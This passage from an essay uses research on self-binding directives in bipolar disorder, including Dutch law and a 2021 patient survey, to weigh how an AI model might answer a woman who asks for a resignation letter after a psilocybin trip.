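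Under Gergel and Owen's proposal, these signs would not be enough to override him. Doctors would first offer the agreed treatment. If he refused it, they would assess his capacity, using the directive as evidence of how his illness usually begins, and could treat him against his will only if he lacked capacity. He could cancel the directive at any time while he had capacity. Gergel and Owen contrast this with a Dutch directive under which any two of eight signs, including unusual spending and buying presents, could lead to six weeks of compulsory treatment. Many healthy people show both of those signs in December, when they buy presents and spend more than usual. The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and updated it in 2020 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

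Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people who reported a diagnosis, and found 77% in favour and 10% against. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour, and most of them said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Of the 65 in this group who were opposed, 26 considered their thinking during an episode valid, and one described being happy and productive while manic.

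The response rate was only about 6%, and the question began by saying that some people consider such statements a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Respondents were presumably well when they answered, and the dispute is partly about whether what people want when well should override what they want when unwell. The survey asked about care plans, so it doesn't show that people would give a chatbot similar authority.

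An assistant could follow a much milder directive. Before taking psilocybin, the woman might have written: "Until next Sunday, save anything I can't undo as a draft." Even someone with no psychiatric history could do this, because people often plan psychedelic trips in advance. If she then tried to cancel the instruction at one in the morning, the assistant could not assess her capacity. A fair compromise would be to let her choose beforehand a delay of a few hours before any cancellation takes effect. First-time users would still have to guess how they will feel afterwards, and some would guess badly.

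### The resignation letter

The possible responses to the woman's request work out differently depending on when she made her decision:

| The assistant's response | If she decided last winter | If the idea came during the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and sends the letter without comment | She gets what she wanted | She may lose a job she would have kept |
| Refuses until she has slept | She is insulted and writes it herself | She may wait, write it herself or stop asking for advice |
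| Writes it with the same note everyone gets | She skips the note | She learns the risks but may not feel that they apply to her |
| Writes it, mentions her lack of sleep and asks whether it must go tonight | She answers a question and sends it | She has a reason to wait |
| Follows an instruction she gave before the trip | She has to wait or cancel the instruction | She gets the delay she asked for |

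Without an advance instruction, writing the letter and asking about tonight seems best. This inconveniences the determined woman very little and gives the impulsive one a chance to reconsider. The assistant could also ask whether she had been thinking of leaving before the trip. This is close to what Mill's passer-by does on the bridge, except that the assistant can ask without holding anyone back.

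The assistant's response should depend on her answer. If she says that she decided last winter and starts a new job on Monday, the assistant should help her send the letter, even if she has slept very little. If she says that she no longer needs an income because she has been chosen to guide humanity, she may understand the risk in the abstract without appreciating that it applies to her. The assistant should tell her plainly that it sees no evidence that she has been chosen and that she will still need money, and suggest that she talk to someone who knows her well. It could give her the draft but decline to send it from her email account that night. This would be only mildly paternalistic, because she could still send the letter herself.
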